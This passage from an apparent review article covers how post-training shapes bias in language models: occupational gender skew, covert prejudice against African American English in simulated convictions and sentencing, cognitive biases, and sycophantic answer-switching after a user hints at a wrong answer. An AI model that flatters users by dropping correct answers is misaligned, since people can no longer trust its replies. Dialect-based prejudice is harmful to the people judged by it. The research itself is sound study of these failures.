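Every occupation gains women and the order stays the same. That is roughly what happened in the real stories, where carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women at every stage. With an artist as the baseline, the odds of a woman were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter and 8.21 times as high for a secretary. (The statistical model gives each stage a single multiplier for all occupations, so it assumes a stable order. The evidence for the stable order comes from the separate rates for each occupation.)

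Whether this reduced bias depends on the standard used. More women carpenters is an improvement if the standard is an even split, but post-training widened the base model's existing gap from US labour statistics. If the standard is that a job title should not suggest a person's sex, the difference between carpenters and secretaries matters most, and most of that difference remained.

The first set of training examples does not explain the shift. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% across its 2.1 million examples, whereas the odds more than doubled. When those examples mentioned one of the occupations in the study, the worker was usually a man. Something other than word frequency must be responsible, and the study does not identify it. Part of the first jump might come from the prompts, because the base model received an opening to continue while the later versions received an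 instruction. The margins of error for the three stages also overlap, so the increases after the first stage are less certain than the overall shift.

When the prompt did state the worker's gender, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied in content. Stories about women were only slightly more varied than the base model's after the first stage, and not significantly more varied after the later stages. A developer who only counted the women in the stories would miss this difference.

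### Prejudice that the usual correction misses

Post-training can also remove a prejudice from the answers to direct questions but leave it in other decisions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared what models associated with African Americans when the prompt named them and what they associated with speakers of African American Language. To test the dialect, they used 2,019 tweets written in it and a translation of each into standard American English, along with unmatched tweets in both. The model had to predict an adjective for someone who writes "I be so happy" or "I am so happy", from a prompt that never mentioned race.

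The study compared the adjectives that models associated with African American English with those that Americans chose to describe African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, but their strongest associations with the dialect alone were all negative. Across all the models, the hidden stereotypes most resembled those of the 1933 survey, but were even less favourable.

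The prejudice affected simulated decisions. In trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When sentencing a murderer to either death or life in prison, they chose death in 27.7% of cases with dialect texts and 22.8% with standard English texts. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

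Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on people's judgements of its answers. The table gives the average favourability of the five strongest adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (race named) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (dialect only) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in overt stereotypes was significant, but the improvement in covert ones was not. The paper's summary that human feedback widens the gap between the two is accurate, but the gap grew because the overt stereotypes improved. There was no clear evidence that the covert ones got worse.

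Similarly, larger models processed the dialect better and had weaker overt stereotypes, but stronger covert ones. The largest size class appears to have contained only one model, so the trend is somewhat uncertain, and all of these models are now old.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train against the racism they recognise, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. If so, nobody had tried to correct the covert prejudice, so it may not be especially hard to correct. The web also contains mocking imitations of African American English, and a larger crawl would add more of these along with more genuine examples.

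### Biases that appear after pretraining

A bias in a finished assistant may not come from its corpus, and one way to check is to swap post-training data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with OLMo 7B and the 11-billion-parameter T5. They trained each model on its own set of instructions and on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors in judgement such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

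Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions did not determine the biases. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no real groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028, so even the better grouping was loose. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result.

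"Pretraining" in this comparison includes more than the corpus. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, size and training objective, so the corpus is only one possible source of the pattern. The base models also showed little of the bias. The table gives scores before and after the developers' own fine-tuning. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the opposite of the human error.

| Bias | OLMo | T5 |
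|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing a certain outcome | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments the same way | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent tendency that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. If they are right, a base model that scores zero can still have the bias in a form the test does not detect.

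For some biases, though, there is not much to bring out. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a prompt hints at a wrong answer. In one test, the user says they think the answer is C. A model that goes along with this shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Other hints included irrelevant facts, wrongly answered examples and a fake earlier reply from the model. The researchers counted the questions on which a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the suggested answer with it.

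| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Base models might switch less often because they can answer fewer questions. But among the questions that Olmo 2 could answer, the switching rate still rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of post-training. The internal states of the four resistant base models contained only a weak trace of the bias, in a mostly different direction from the trace in the post-trained models.

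These models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. Post-training teaches a model to pay attention to what the user writes, so some of the change may be a side effect of following instructions. Either way, the problem mostly arises after pretraining, so more balanced web text would do little to reduce it.

Qwen is the exception, possibly because its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. If so, a bias that began in post-training has entered the next model's corpus, much as in the feedback loops described earlier. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it.

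A bias that arises late can still be hard to remove. When the researchers shifted the post-trained models' internal states away from the bias, they recovered 7% to 20% of the lost answers while keeping at least 90% of the correct ones.

Correcting the post-training data may do more. Developers often train a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores an assistant's output during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length, jargon and vagueness accompany the preferred answers in this data, so reward models learn to give higher scores for the features themselves. The researchers rewrote rejected answers to add the unwanted feature, then trained the reward model to still score the originally preferred answer higher. This reduced the model's excess preference for all five features tested, with the largest reductions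 for jargon and vagueness.
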